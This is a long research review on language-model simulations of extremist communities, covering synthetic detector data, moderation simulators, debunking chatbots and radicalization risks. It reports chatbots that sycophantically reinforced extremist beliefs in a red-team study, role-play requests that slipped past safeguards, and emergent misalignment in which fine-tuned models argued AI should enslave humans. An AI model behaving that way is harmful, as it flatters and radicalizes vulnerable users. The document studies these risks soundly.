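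The study doesn't show how synthetic examples compare with the same number of real ones, because the team didn't train a detector on real posts. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that kind of comparison for malware. Detectors trained on real samples were nearly perfect, and adding synthetic samples made them slightly worse in most cases. Those trained only on synthetic samples did much worse. Malware is a very different problem, but the same three-way comparison would work for extremist posts.

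### Why a useful example need not be typical

A detector has to learn p(label | post), the probability that a given post is hateful. A faithful simulation also has to match p(post), how often the group writes each kind of post. These goals can conflict. On the imaginary incel forum where 2% of posts legitimize violence, a typical sample of 1,000 posts contains only 20 of them. The simulation that exaggerates the theme tenfold supplies 200, which makes it a much less accurate picture of the forum but probably a better training set, as long as each post is realistic and correctly labeled.

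Unusual examples can also teach a detector more than typical ones. A post that quotes a slur to object to it may be rare, but it helps a detector learn that a slur alone doesn't make a post hateful, whereas the hundredth obvious insult adds almost nothing. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) applies the same principle to a harmless task, finding references to datasets in documents. Its synthetic passages are explicitly meant to cover missing cases, not to reproduce the real distribution.

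Zhang and colleagues' results support using varied training examples. With the number of examples fixed at 10,000, their detector improved when the examples covered 34 target groups instead of five, or came from eight models instead of one. The gains were between 2 and 7 points, depending on whether one uses the paper's text or its table, which disagree. For 12 groups that a small model handled badly, training on all 34 groups gave an average score of 79.9, while training only on texts about the group in question gave 55.6. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the first training set was more than 30 times as large.

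Some kinds of fidelity still matter for training a detector, especially vocabulary. If simulated members use open slurs where real ones use coded terms, the detector will learn to find posts that a simple word filter would catch. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that text from models trained on synthetic data tends to converge on the most common patterns. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that synthetic abuse can carry over or amplify the biases of the model that wrote it. In the *PersonaHate* collection, the judges labeled only about 4% of the commercial models' texts as hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the downloadable models. As a result, about 95% of the hateful texts came from five small downloadable models, and a detector trained on them may partly be learning those models' style.

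It is unknown whether the hateful personas needed to be realistic. Human raters gave them 4.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the posts they were based on, and judged 59% of a sample of the generated texts to be human-written. But a single post reveals little about its writer, so a persona can match the post but misrepresent the person who wrote it. The 4chan personas produced hate speech about three times as often as the ordinary personas, but their texts were less varied. The main experiments didn't include a detector trained without the 4chan personas, so they don't show whether simulating extremists helped.

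In the most practical result, the team used only 540 synthetic examples on six newer topics, including masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot, to raise Cardiff-RoBERTa's score on posts about those topics from 61.1 to 72.7. Moderators could use this method to update a detector within days of a news event. But all six topics predate the release of the models that generated the examples, so the models' training data probably included a great deal about them. It would include much less about slang that a forum invented last week.

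### Twenty-four real examples of extremism

Hate speech and extremism overlap, but a detector for one may miss much of the other. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, worked on extremism directly. They were one of 35 teams in a contest to classify chat messages from the online game *World of Tanks* into six categories. Only 24 of the 42,959 training messages were labeled as extremism, and the team added 100 synthetic extremist messages.

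Their best system came seventh, with a macro F1 of 0.588. This is the plain average of the scores for the six categories:

macro F1 = (F1₀ + F1₁ + … + F1₅) / 6

Extremism therefore counts for a sixth of the total despite its rarity. If the synthetic messages had raised the score for extremism from 0 to 0.3, the average would have risen by 0.05, a large effect in this contest. The paper can't show whether this happened, because all three versions of the system it compares, which scored 0.525, 0.551 and 0.588, include the 100 synthetic messages. It also gives no separate score for extremism, as Karki and colleagues acknowledge.

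Researchers could easily train the same system without the synthetic messages, but they would struggle to measure the difference. The validation and test data together contain about 10,000 messages. If extremism is as rare there as in the training data, only about six of those messages would be extremist, and the score would depend on one or two of them.

The real examples are questionable too. The one the paper prints is a misspelled outburst in capitals that seems to be a player's complaint about teammates all driving to the same side of the map, with "Russians" and "Nazis" used as insults. It is hard to read this as a belief that hostility is necessary. Karki and colleagues note that their synthetic messages are grammatically cleaner than real game chat, so a detector could learn to recognize tidy political slogans and still miss what players write.

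Even a good detector of extremist posts meets only some of prevention workers' needs. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that most models classify posts rather than people. A worker who wants to offer someone help has to know whether that person is at risk, and a single angry message is rarely enough to tell. False alarms are also common.

### Trying out moderation rules on simulated users

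Outside researchers rarely get to test a moderation rule on a real platform. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) introduces COSMOS, a simulator built for such tests. It runs every conversation twice, once with moderation and once without. The two runs have the same users, sequence of actions and random seed, so they stay identical until a moderator intervenes. Any later difference must come from the intervention, directly or through other users' reactions to it.

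The 30 simulated users have demographic traits drawn from a US survey and personality scores based on Reddit users. They discuss subjects such as abortion and climate change, and a model without the usual safeguards writes their posts. When a program rates a post as toxic, the user either moves closer to a ban or receives a moderator's message, which the model sees before writing as that user again. The team ran five simulations and added up the toxicity scores of all the posts and comments in each.

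| Intervention | Change in total toxicity | Posts and comments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same message for everyone | −2% | none |
| Personalized message, any tone | −8% | none |
| Personalized message, fixed tone (two versions) | −2% and −3% | none |
| Ban after the second toxic post | about −50% | 45% |
| Ban after the ninth toxic post | about −6% | 4% |

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalized moderation works best, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The effect of the best of the three personalized messages ranged from nothing to an 11% reduction. It was statistically significant in four of the five runs, but three of those met only a threshold that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm, rather than the usual 5%. The other two personalized messages did little better than the standard one.

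In the simulation, bans reduce toxicity largely by reducing the number of posts. Since the measure adds up toxicity over all posts, deleting 45% of them at random would reduce it by about 45%. The strict ban reduced it by about 50%, only slightly more than random deletion would. In the team's own check of how well the strict ban selected posts to remove, it scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Simulated users also can't open a new account or follow a banned friend to another site, so the simulation leaves out two of the main reasons bans fail.

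Fidone and colleagues compared the simulated users' unmoderated behavior with real data from Reddit. They tested several versions of the prompt and chose the one whose distribution of toxicity was closest to Reddit's, so the match is partly a result of that choice. Toxicity correlated with the same personality traits in simulated users as in real ones, but more strongly. For agreeableness, the correlation was −0.32 in the simulation and −0.18 on Reddit, which is another sign that models rely too heavily on the persona. They also estimate that about 7% of the simulated posts and comments were garbled or otherwise not believable.

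They didn't compare the simulated users' responses to moderation with those of real people, and they list this as future work. That comparison matters most for deciding whether the simulation can help moderators. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji analyzed, the simulated answers were individually realistic but didn't give accurate estimates of the intervention's effects. A model may comply with a polite request to calm down because developers trained it to follow instructions, whereas a real user might feel ashamed or furious. The simulated users were also ordinary people with a range of personalities, so even a perfect match with real people would be little evidence of how committed extremists would respond.

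Experiments on real platforms give mixed results. A CREST review by Ellie Rogers covers automated counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or extremist posts or offer an alternative view. In a 2021 study by Bilewicz and colleagues, a bot posing as a man replied to aggressive comments in two Reddit communities. Over the next 60 days, the share of aggressive comments fell among the people it answered but hardly changed in a control group. But the control group came from other communities, so something else may have changed in the two that the bot joined.

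In 2024, Bär and colleagues used Twitter to test replies written by a language model. These worked less well than replies written by people, and users who saw them went on to post more hate than before. The researchers suggest that users may have recognized the replies as machine-written and resented them. The study shows that a well-meant automated message can backfire, which none of the message types in COSMOS did on average. It doesn't refute the COSMOS result, because a public reply isn't the same as a moderator's message.

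### Practice for teachers, police and prevention workers

A simulated extremist could also serve as a practice partner. A teacher could rehearse a conversation with a pupil who has started repeating white supremacist slogans, and make mistakes without losing the pupil's trust. Fidelity matters because a trainee who practices on a caricature may learn to rebut slogans but be unprepared for someone who is funny, lonely or evasive.

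The closest classroom research is about bullying. In *A Piece of Theatre*, Hedderich, Shim and colleagues (2024) gave 13 middle-school teachers a tool for building chatbots that teach pupils to stand up for victims of online bullying. A teacher diagrams what a pupil might do, such as joining in or staying silent, and writes sample replies for each case. The tool turns this into a chatbot that talks to the pupil about a bullying incident on a mock social network. The teacher can test the chatbot by playing a pupil or by using answers from simulated pupils.

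The teachers were enthusiastic and saw themselves as playwrights. They wanted pupils to try out bad reactions as well as good ones, within limits the teacher had set. This is useful to designers because it suggests that trainers want control over the script more than a perfectly lifelike character. But no pupils took part, so the study can't show whether anyone learned to help a victim. Hedderich and colleagues say that most earlier chatbots of this kind had been mock-ups in which a hidden person wrote the replies, and that nobody had tested one with real users over time.

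Similar projects exist in neighboring fields. ERCIM News' *Using LLMs in Professional Training* describes software that lets police investigators practice interviewing simulated children. Investigators who question a child badly reach the wrong conclusion about the case, which is meant to teach them the consequences of poor questioning. Researchers have yet to study how much they learn. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) tests whether people find a practice partner for child-helpline counselors more believable and engaging when it uses a language model than when it follows fixed rules. Both qualities probably help keep trainees interested, but a simulation can have them without being accurate.

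Some tools deal with radicalization itself. The University of Kent offers Zak, a simulation about how recruiters groom young people, for use by teachers, youth workers and child-protection staff. It aims to teach critical thinking and how to raise a concern, among other things. Pupils could learn these from a scripted story, so Zak doesn't depend on an accurate model of a recruiter.

No published study seems to have shown that practice with a simulated extremist improves anyone's work with real ones. *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy brief from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, mentions attempts to test counter-messages on "terrorist chatbots" and projects that use chatbots to "de-radicalize" people in rehabilitation programs. But it calls the effectiveness of most uses of generative AI in preventing extremism "largely unproven" and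 says that the known projects haven't shared evaluation data.

A trial would be feasible, though expensive. Trainers could randomly assign prevention workers to practice with a chatbot, with an actor or not at all. Former extremists who didn't know which training each worker had received could then play clients and rate the conversations. Trainers should also check for harm. *Rehearsal* (2023), which describes a system for practicing arguments with a simulated opponent, warns that training differs from real life and that simulated characters can reinforce stereotypes. For example, a police officer who had practiced repeatedly with the same angry, simulated jihadist might well handle a frightened teenager worse than an officer who hadn't practiced at all.

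Language models can also help prevention workers without imitating extremists. Rogers describes a 2021 tool by Chung and colleagues that found anti-Muslim posts on Twitter and drafted replies in three languages. The activists who tried it said correcting a draft took less time than writing from scratch, although the drafts often needed changes. The tool has to interpret a hateful post well enough to answer it, but it doesn't have to simulate the person who wrote it.

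### Conversations with real conspiracy believers

The strongest evidence that a language model can change fringe beliefs comes from trials in which the model tries to persuade real believers. According to the OSCE's brief, a chatbot called DebunkBot appeared to produce a lasting drop in belief in a variety of conspiracy theories, and a follow-up study found that persuasion worked better with facts than without them.

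Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether this works within days of an event, when few facts are known. (Thomas Costello, who led the study, is not the William Costello who studies incels.) They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second, all American adults whose own accounts of the event suggested a conspiracy.

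Half of the participants discussed their theory with a model instructed to talk them out of it. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Effect of the conversation on belief | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the chat about pets | −7.0 points | −7.5 points |
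| Compared with the list of facts | −5.6 points | −6.5 points |

The effect was modest but real for a conversation of about seven minutes, and it was similar for supporters of both main parties. More people dropped out of the debunking conversation than out of the other groups, but the researchers counted dropouts as unchanged and still found the effect. When little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for evidence and check sources.

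The longer-term evidence is weaker. When a second attempt on Trump's life followed two months after the first, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to believe that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for which participants returned for the follow-up.

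These trials are about conspiracy belief and don't show that a chatbot can turn someone away from violence. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low (about 12 out of 100 in both the debunking group and the pet group). More than half of the people who completed the screening counted as believers, which means many of the believers held a common suspicion and didn't belong to a fringe community. The participants had also signed up to take surveys. Costello and colleagues say that getting people to discuss conspiracies with an AI is a substantial challenge, and it would be harder with members of a closed extremist forum.

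The trials would make a good test for simulated believers. Researchers could build a persona from what each participant wrote before the conversation, have the same model try to persuade it, and check whether its belief also falls by about 7 points more than in a chat about pets. One reason to expect a much larger fall is that, in the study by Chen and colleagues, five extremists with fixed answers shifted most models' simulated populations by nearly half the length of the scale. If simulated believers are also too easy to persuade, a counter-extremism team that tested its messages on them would greatly overestimate their effect on real people.

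## How could a model of an extremist community radicalize real people?

If chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, they might also talk people into them. Synthetic radicalization, in which machine-made extremist content or characters radicalize real people, could happen in three main ways. A model could write propaganda in a group's own language. It could play a character who befriends someone and reinforces their grievances. Or a model that researchers built to study a group could leak, and the group could use it. There is good evidence that models can produce the necessary text, but the evidence that such text has radicalized anyone consists of a few individual cases, in which it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life.

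### Propaganda in a group's own language

Extremist groups need writers who know their jargon, enemies and favorite stories. A language model can do some of this writing at almost no cost, and it can also translate it.

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-3 prompts based on right-wing extremist narratives and judged whether its answers were ideologically consistent, accurate and credible. GPT-3 wrote much better extremist text than GPT-2 and could imitate conversation, informational writing and persuasive writing. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies. The later survey in which experts could barely recognize fake ISIS and incel texts supports McGuffie and Newhouse's view that such text can be credible. But neither study tested the text on potential recruits.

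In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a freely available model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. He then had bots use it to write about 15,000 posts on the board in a day, without telling the people there. He also released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which soon blocked downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning what he had done. The episode showed that one person could flood a forum with imitations of its members, but nobody seems to have measured whether the posts changed any reader's views.

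The machine-written posts on /pol/ may have changed very little. Visitors could already read thousands of similar posts by people, and they wouldn't read twice as much because the forum had twice as many posts. Machine-written propaganda would probably matter more where people write little of it, for example in a language that few of a group's members write well.

### Chatbots that befriend and reinforce

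A chatbot can respond to one person's grievances at any hour, with nobody else present to object. Even a chatbot that doesn't start out extremist can confirm a user's extremist ideology, because chatbots tend to agree with their users (known as sycophancy). A chatbot tuned to represent an extremist community could also introduce the ideology itself.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) is the most detailed test of this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism, published it in July 2026 with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper cites earlier ISD work that found one-to-one conversation more relevant to radicalization than general exposure to extremist content.

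Two analysts posed as users and talked to ten systems about three subjects: antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Each subject had three phases. In the "priming" phase, the user was curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist. In the "reinforcement" phase, the user already held extreme beliefs, and in the "behavioral escalation" phase, the user wanted to act on them. Each conversation had ten prompts. The first two were fixed, and the analyst improvised the other eight from a script. This produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies.

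The analysts rated each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). The table counts replies rated 4 or higher, which clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or did something worse.

| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama on Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
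| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya comes from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and is the closest thing in the test to a public model of an extremist community. Its replies followed white Christian nationalist narratives on all three subjects and often introduced conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned. It was most aggressive in the priming phase, when users were only curious. In that phase, 97% of its replies encouraged or escalated extreme views, compared with 60% in the reinforcement phase. This is worrying because a recruiter would most want to reach curious newcomers, and Gab's app has been in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026.

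The other nine systems produced 54 high-risk replies, or one in 30. About 6% of replies from companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, were high-risk, compared with 2% for general-purpose chatbots. But Nomi accounted for two-thirds of the companions' high-risk replies, and Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, produced more than either of the other two companions. The analysts had also set up the companion characters as loyal, "edgy" and "judgement-free" friends who weren't afraid to speak the truth, so some of the difference may come from those instructions. Giving the general-purpose chatbots the same personality would show how much.

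Excluding Arya, the systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose the most, by 1.5 points from 1.4, and in some conversations it began by rejecting extremist claims and ended by making them. Claude's score didn't rise. Dukić and colleagues suggest that early caution may lose its influence as a conversation gets longer, or that developers reward models for pleasing users. Another possible reason is that the analysts were told to press harder when they noticed harmful framing or inconsistent reasoning, so a system that made one mistake then faced tougher prompts. Repeating the test with ten fixed prompts would separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more persistent user.

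The safeguards also didn't become stronger as the users became more extreme. Excluding Arya, average risk was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in the reinforcement phase and 1.7 when the user wanted to act.

Dukić and colleagues conclude that high-risk replies mostly reinforced conspiracy theories, which appeared in 121 of the 216. But Arya produced 104 of those 121. In the other systems' replies, conspiracy theories and encouragement to take political action, such as protesting, each appeared 17 times. Some replies about misogyny directed users to real communities and influencers, including Andrew Tate and Men Going Their Own Way, a movement of men who avoid women. A chatbot could therefore contribute to radicalization by introducing users to people who then radicalize them.

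Dukić and colleagues write that no system suggested or encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued against it. That is hard to reconcile with their own count of 29 replies, 26 of them from Arya, that encouraged users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. They also give two figures for how often mainstream systems actively encouraged extreme views, 48 replies in the text and 25 in the tables. The lower figure fits their overall totals better.

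All these results concern what chatbots wrote. Analysts played the users and were in no danger of being persuaded. Real users might argue back, lose interest or never raise the subject. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how conversations about extremist topics relate to what people later do.

### From traditional homemaking to the far right

A model may expose users to extremist ideas even if they never mention extremism. Tradwives are women who promote a return to traditional roles as wives and homemakers. According to Inkstick Media, some of them mix references to white nationalism into posts about makeup and baking, sometimes through hashtags. A model trained on such posts could learn to associate makeup and baking with white nationalism.

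*Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* tested GPT-4o and Gemini by asking them to summarize fairly harmless tradwife content over several turns, varying the wording of the requests, with a sample of 896. Harmless requests could get past the safeguards and produce potentially radicalizing content and associations, especially when the prompt involved role-play or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the prompt. The European Commission's *LLMs Promote Radicalization via Engagement with Extremist Content and Communities* (2026), a summary of a conference talk on the study, says that some of the associations involved violent extremist organizations.

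The role-play result matters most here because asking a model to speak as a member of a community is persona prompting. A more faithful simulation of some tradwives would make more connections to the far right, since some real tradwives make them. But these connections aren't always harmful. A summary might warn readers about white nationalist hashtags or recommend an account that uses them, and only the recommendation is likely to recruit anyone. The study tested models, so it can't show whether people would follow the connections.

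### Cases involving real people

In 2021, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika and had come to believe it was an angelic being guiding his destiny. Dukić and colleagues write that the chatbot's constant affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral, although it never explicitly advocated terrorism. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

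A more recent case is that of Jonathan Gavalas, the subject of a lawsuit against Google over its Gemini chatbot. The New Republic argues that his case shows chatbots can push vulnerable people toward radicalization in the first place, and Dukić and colleagues cite it as a case where a chatbot led a user to consider a mass-casualty attack. However, the lawsuit's claims are allegations, and The New Republic compares the process to building a personal mythology, which is quite different from adopting the beliefs of an existing group.

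An extremist's use of AI also doesn't show that AI radicalized him. *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a youth who had just turned 14 at the time of his offenses told the court he first saw extremist content on TikTok. None of these three cases is known to have involved a model built to imitate an extremist community, but the Windsor case suggests that a character can reinforce violent beliefs without such imitation if it keeps agreeing with the user.

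### Research models that leak or find new uses

Suppose researchers tune a model on a jihadist channel to test moderation software. Someone who obtains a copy could use it to write propaganda or run a chatbot, and the researchers couldn't switch it off. Blocking downloads of GPT-4chan, for example, couldn't remove the copies people already had.

*'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) describes how a download link for Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on 4chan about a week after the company released it to approved researchers only. Within two weeks of the leak, users there had altered the model, and screenshots show versions of it repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories.

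Some users built characters that imitated the people they hated. "Antifa Patty", for example, was a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called almost everything racist or capitalist. Siegel worries that extremists who talk to such caricatures will become more prejudiced against the real groups. This danger would differ from that of a simulated recruiter, because the extremists would be simulating their enemies. But the evidence consists of screenshots, and the effects on users are a prediction.

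The LLaMA leak shows how quickly forum users can adapt a general-purpose model, but not how much they would gain from a ready-made model of their own community. They might gain little, since they know their own jargon and can now download far better models than LLaMA. A leaked research model would help them most if it were trained on data they lacked, such as another group's private chats or data about which messages persuade people. Models that only predict survey answers would be much less useful to a propagandist.

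### Emergent misalignment

A model tuned on extremist posts might also become harmful on subjects that the community never discusses. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then answered questions unrelated to code with malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

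Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 datasets, including flawed code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. For each kind, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad replies before tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. If tuning raises the share from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5, because the model has moved half of the way from its starting point to the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B.

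The Qwen result doesn't prove that newer models are immune, because Domingues and colleagues used a method that adjusts only some parts of a model, and it reached fewer of them in Qwen's unusual design. Part of Ministral's high score may also come from a general loss of ability.

They count behavior as emergent only if both the question and the harmful content fall outside the subject of the training data. If a model tuned on an incel forum insults women, it has only learned what was in the posts. If it also began recommending dangerous doses of medicine, that would be emergent misalignment. The 49 training sets they collected from earlier research include political opinions, deliberately "evil" answers and 90 examples designed to suggest Adolf Hitler, but no archive of an extremist community's posts.

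Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) come closer to the question in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, which uses one-sided text that wasn't extremist. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. One pair of sets used 200 economics questions, with right-leaning answers in one set and left-leaning answers in the other. The answers were written in dry academic language, and all of the text passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then asked leading questions meant to draw out hard-right or hard-left views, and another model scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

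| Training text | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False claims about food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Another right-leaning model, trained on the same economics answers reworded in a chatbot's conversational tone, claimed that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. The left-leaning model in the table defended political violence when asked to make the best case for it. A model trained on 100 conversations favoring country music over pop and hip-hop scored 0.65 on the hard-right questions. Graham and colleagues conclude that the models inferred an ideology from the text and applied it to new subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the right-leaning economics model's scores rose about as much on hard-left questions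 as on hard-right ones. Tuning may also have made the models less restrained in general.

Putting five of the training examples in a prompt had a similar but much smaller effect. The amount of text could explain part of the gap, since the tuned economics models were trained on 200 examples four times each. Still, if tuning on mild economics text can have this effect, it would be unwise to assume that a model tuned on an extremist forum will misbehave only on the subjects the forum discusses most.

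Real forum posts may have a weaker effect. Most of the training sets that cause emergent misalignment are machine-written, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that text written by people caused it only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But researchers who want hostile characters often start from models without safeguards, which may already be slightly misaligned.

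How far the damage would spread depends on its cause, which is disputed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes broad misalignment to "misaligned persona" features inside the model, including one for a toxic persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Blocking one group of internal patterns during tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding the patterns to an untuned model produced it. If this explanation is right, extremist posts could activate a malicious character that behaves badly on almost any subject.

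*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects that account. It found that tuned models gave more "evil" answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from that data and how evil the answers were. If so, a model tuned on an incel forum would be most dangerous on nearby subjects such as dating, and mostly harmless on unrelated ones such as tax returns. The correlation is more useful for predicting where the effect will appear, but the intervention is stronger evidence about what causes it. Both accounts could be partly right if the malicious character appears more readily on familiar subjects.

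None of these studies shows emergent misalignment from an extremist community's own posts. A direct test would tune one copy of a model on an extremist forum and another on an equally crude but harmless forum, then ask both about unrelated subjects. The harmless forum is a necessary control because *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that swearing alone can change a model's behavior. Researchers should also test each copy at several points during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early might let a model keep a community's language without becoming broadly misaligned.

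## What goes wrong when people trust an inaccurate simulation?

An inaccurate simulation does harm when someone acts on it. No agency seems to have published a case where it used simulated extremists to make a decision about real ones, so the best available evidence comes from related research on hate-speech detection, surveys, and how groups see each other.

### From a wrong picture to a wrong decision

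A flattened simulation, in which every member gives the typical answer, hides the members who are easiest to help. Suppose 200 of an extremist forum's 1,000 members have doubts, and a message about an exit program would lead 20 of them, and nobody else, to get in touch. If every simulated member answers as a committed one would, the simulation predicts no response, and an agency that trusted it would drop the message. The same flattening hides members who reject violence. Suchecki and Florès conclude that synthetic respondents can help pretest questionnaires and compare broad segments of a population, but that their study's results don't support using them as a guide to differences within a segment.

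Too little variety also makes results look more certain than they are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic survey respondents, warns that researchers who plan a study from such data will expect too large an effect and recruit too few people. If the true effect is half the expected size, the study needs about four times as many participants as planned. Without them, a prevention program that works modestly could appear not to work.

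Agreement among simulated people is also misleading. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reached identical answers more often than human groups did, and that when nearly all of them agreed, they were mostly wrong. On a subjective task, the simulated groups agreed too little. If ten simulated forum members all predict the same reaction to a ban, an analyst therefore shouldn't count their predictions as ten independent pieces of evidence.

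A simulation that exaggerates support for violence can reverse a moderation decision. On the imaginary incel forum, 2% of real posts and 20% of simulated ones legitimize violence. A platform might close any forum where the figure exceeds 10% and otherwise remove only the offending posts. If it relied on the simulation, it would close a forum that its own rule would keep open, and members who reject violence would lose the forum along with the few who don't.

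A simulation that is too mild can leave people unprepared. A prevention worker who has practiced only with simulated extremists who concede after one good argument may have no plan for someone who makes threats. Detection tools can be unprepared too. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech detectors on 240,000 tweets randomly sampled from one day, covering eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Detectors did better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labeled data made no clear difference. Political hate made up as much as 66% of hateful tweets in German, but most datasets underrepresent it, and the detectors missed it disproportionately often. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the targets of hate rather than its tone, and a correlation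 across twelve languages and countries can't establish the cause.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When extremists are rare, most of the people a detector flags can be innocent of extremism, even if the detector works well in tests. Suppose 0.5% of a platform's 100,000 users are extremists, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 450 extremists and 1,990 other people, so only about 18% of its flags would be correct. In a synthetic test with equal numbers of extremists and other people, about 98% would be correct.

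| | Real platform | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists | 500 | 500 |
| Other people | 99,500 | 500 |
| Extremists flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Other people flagged | 1,990 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 98% |
| F1 score | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If π is the share of extremists, s the share of them it catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

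πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

and this falls as π falls. Balanced data can be useful for training a detector. The mistake is to report a score from a balanced test as though it applied to a real platform.

A developer who knows the real share of extremists, π, can correct for it with the formula, but the false-positive rate, f, is harder to find. If f is really 5% instead of 2%, only 8% of flags are right. For 90% of flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 50 of the 99,500 people who aren't extremists, or 0.05%. To be 95% confident that f is that low, the developer would have to test the detector on about 6,000 ordinary users with no false positives. Those users would have to be real, because simulated ones may be easier to tell from extremists.

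Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech detectors did much worse on random tweets than on test sentences. They measured average precision, which is the share of flags that are right, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. Across the detectors, it was 87.2% on hand-built test sentences, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, of which only 0.7% were hateful. Part of the drop is due to hateful tweets being so rare. But the detectors also confused hatred with ordinary rudeness, and some of the tweets they wrongly scored as most hateful were quoting someone else's hate speech. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and platforms' private ones may be better.

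Whether 18% is good enough depends on what happens to the people the detector flags. There are 4.4 wrong flags for every right one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile only if the good done by stopping one extremist is more than 4.4 times the harm done by acting against one innocent person. A quick look by a moderator could easily meet that standard, but a ban or a report to the police might not. Review takes a lot of labor, however. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, with the best public detectors, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone, to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets.

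### Who pays for the mistakes

A detector will mostly misflag people who resemble its targets, such as devout members of a religious minority, supporters of an unpopular party or patients who discuss their illness online. Chu and colleagues describe the risks for patients in the ethics statement of their eating-disorder study. Diagnosing a whole community means misdiagnosing some of its members, which could lead to unwarranted bans or the removal of their posts. Members who expect surveillance may censor themselves or leave, for fear that revealing a problem will bring unwanted intervention. The community would then lose the trust that makes it useful to them.

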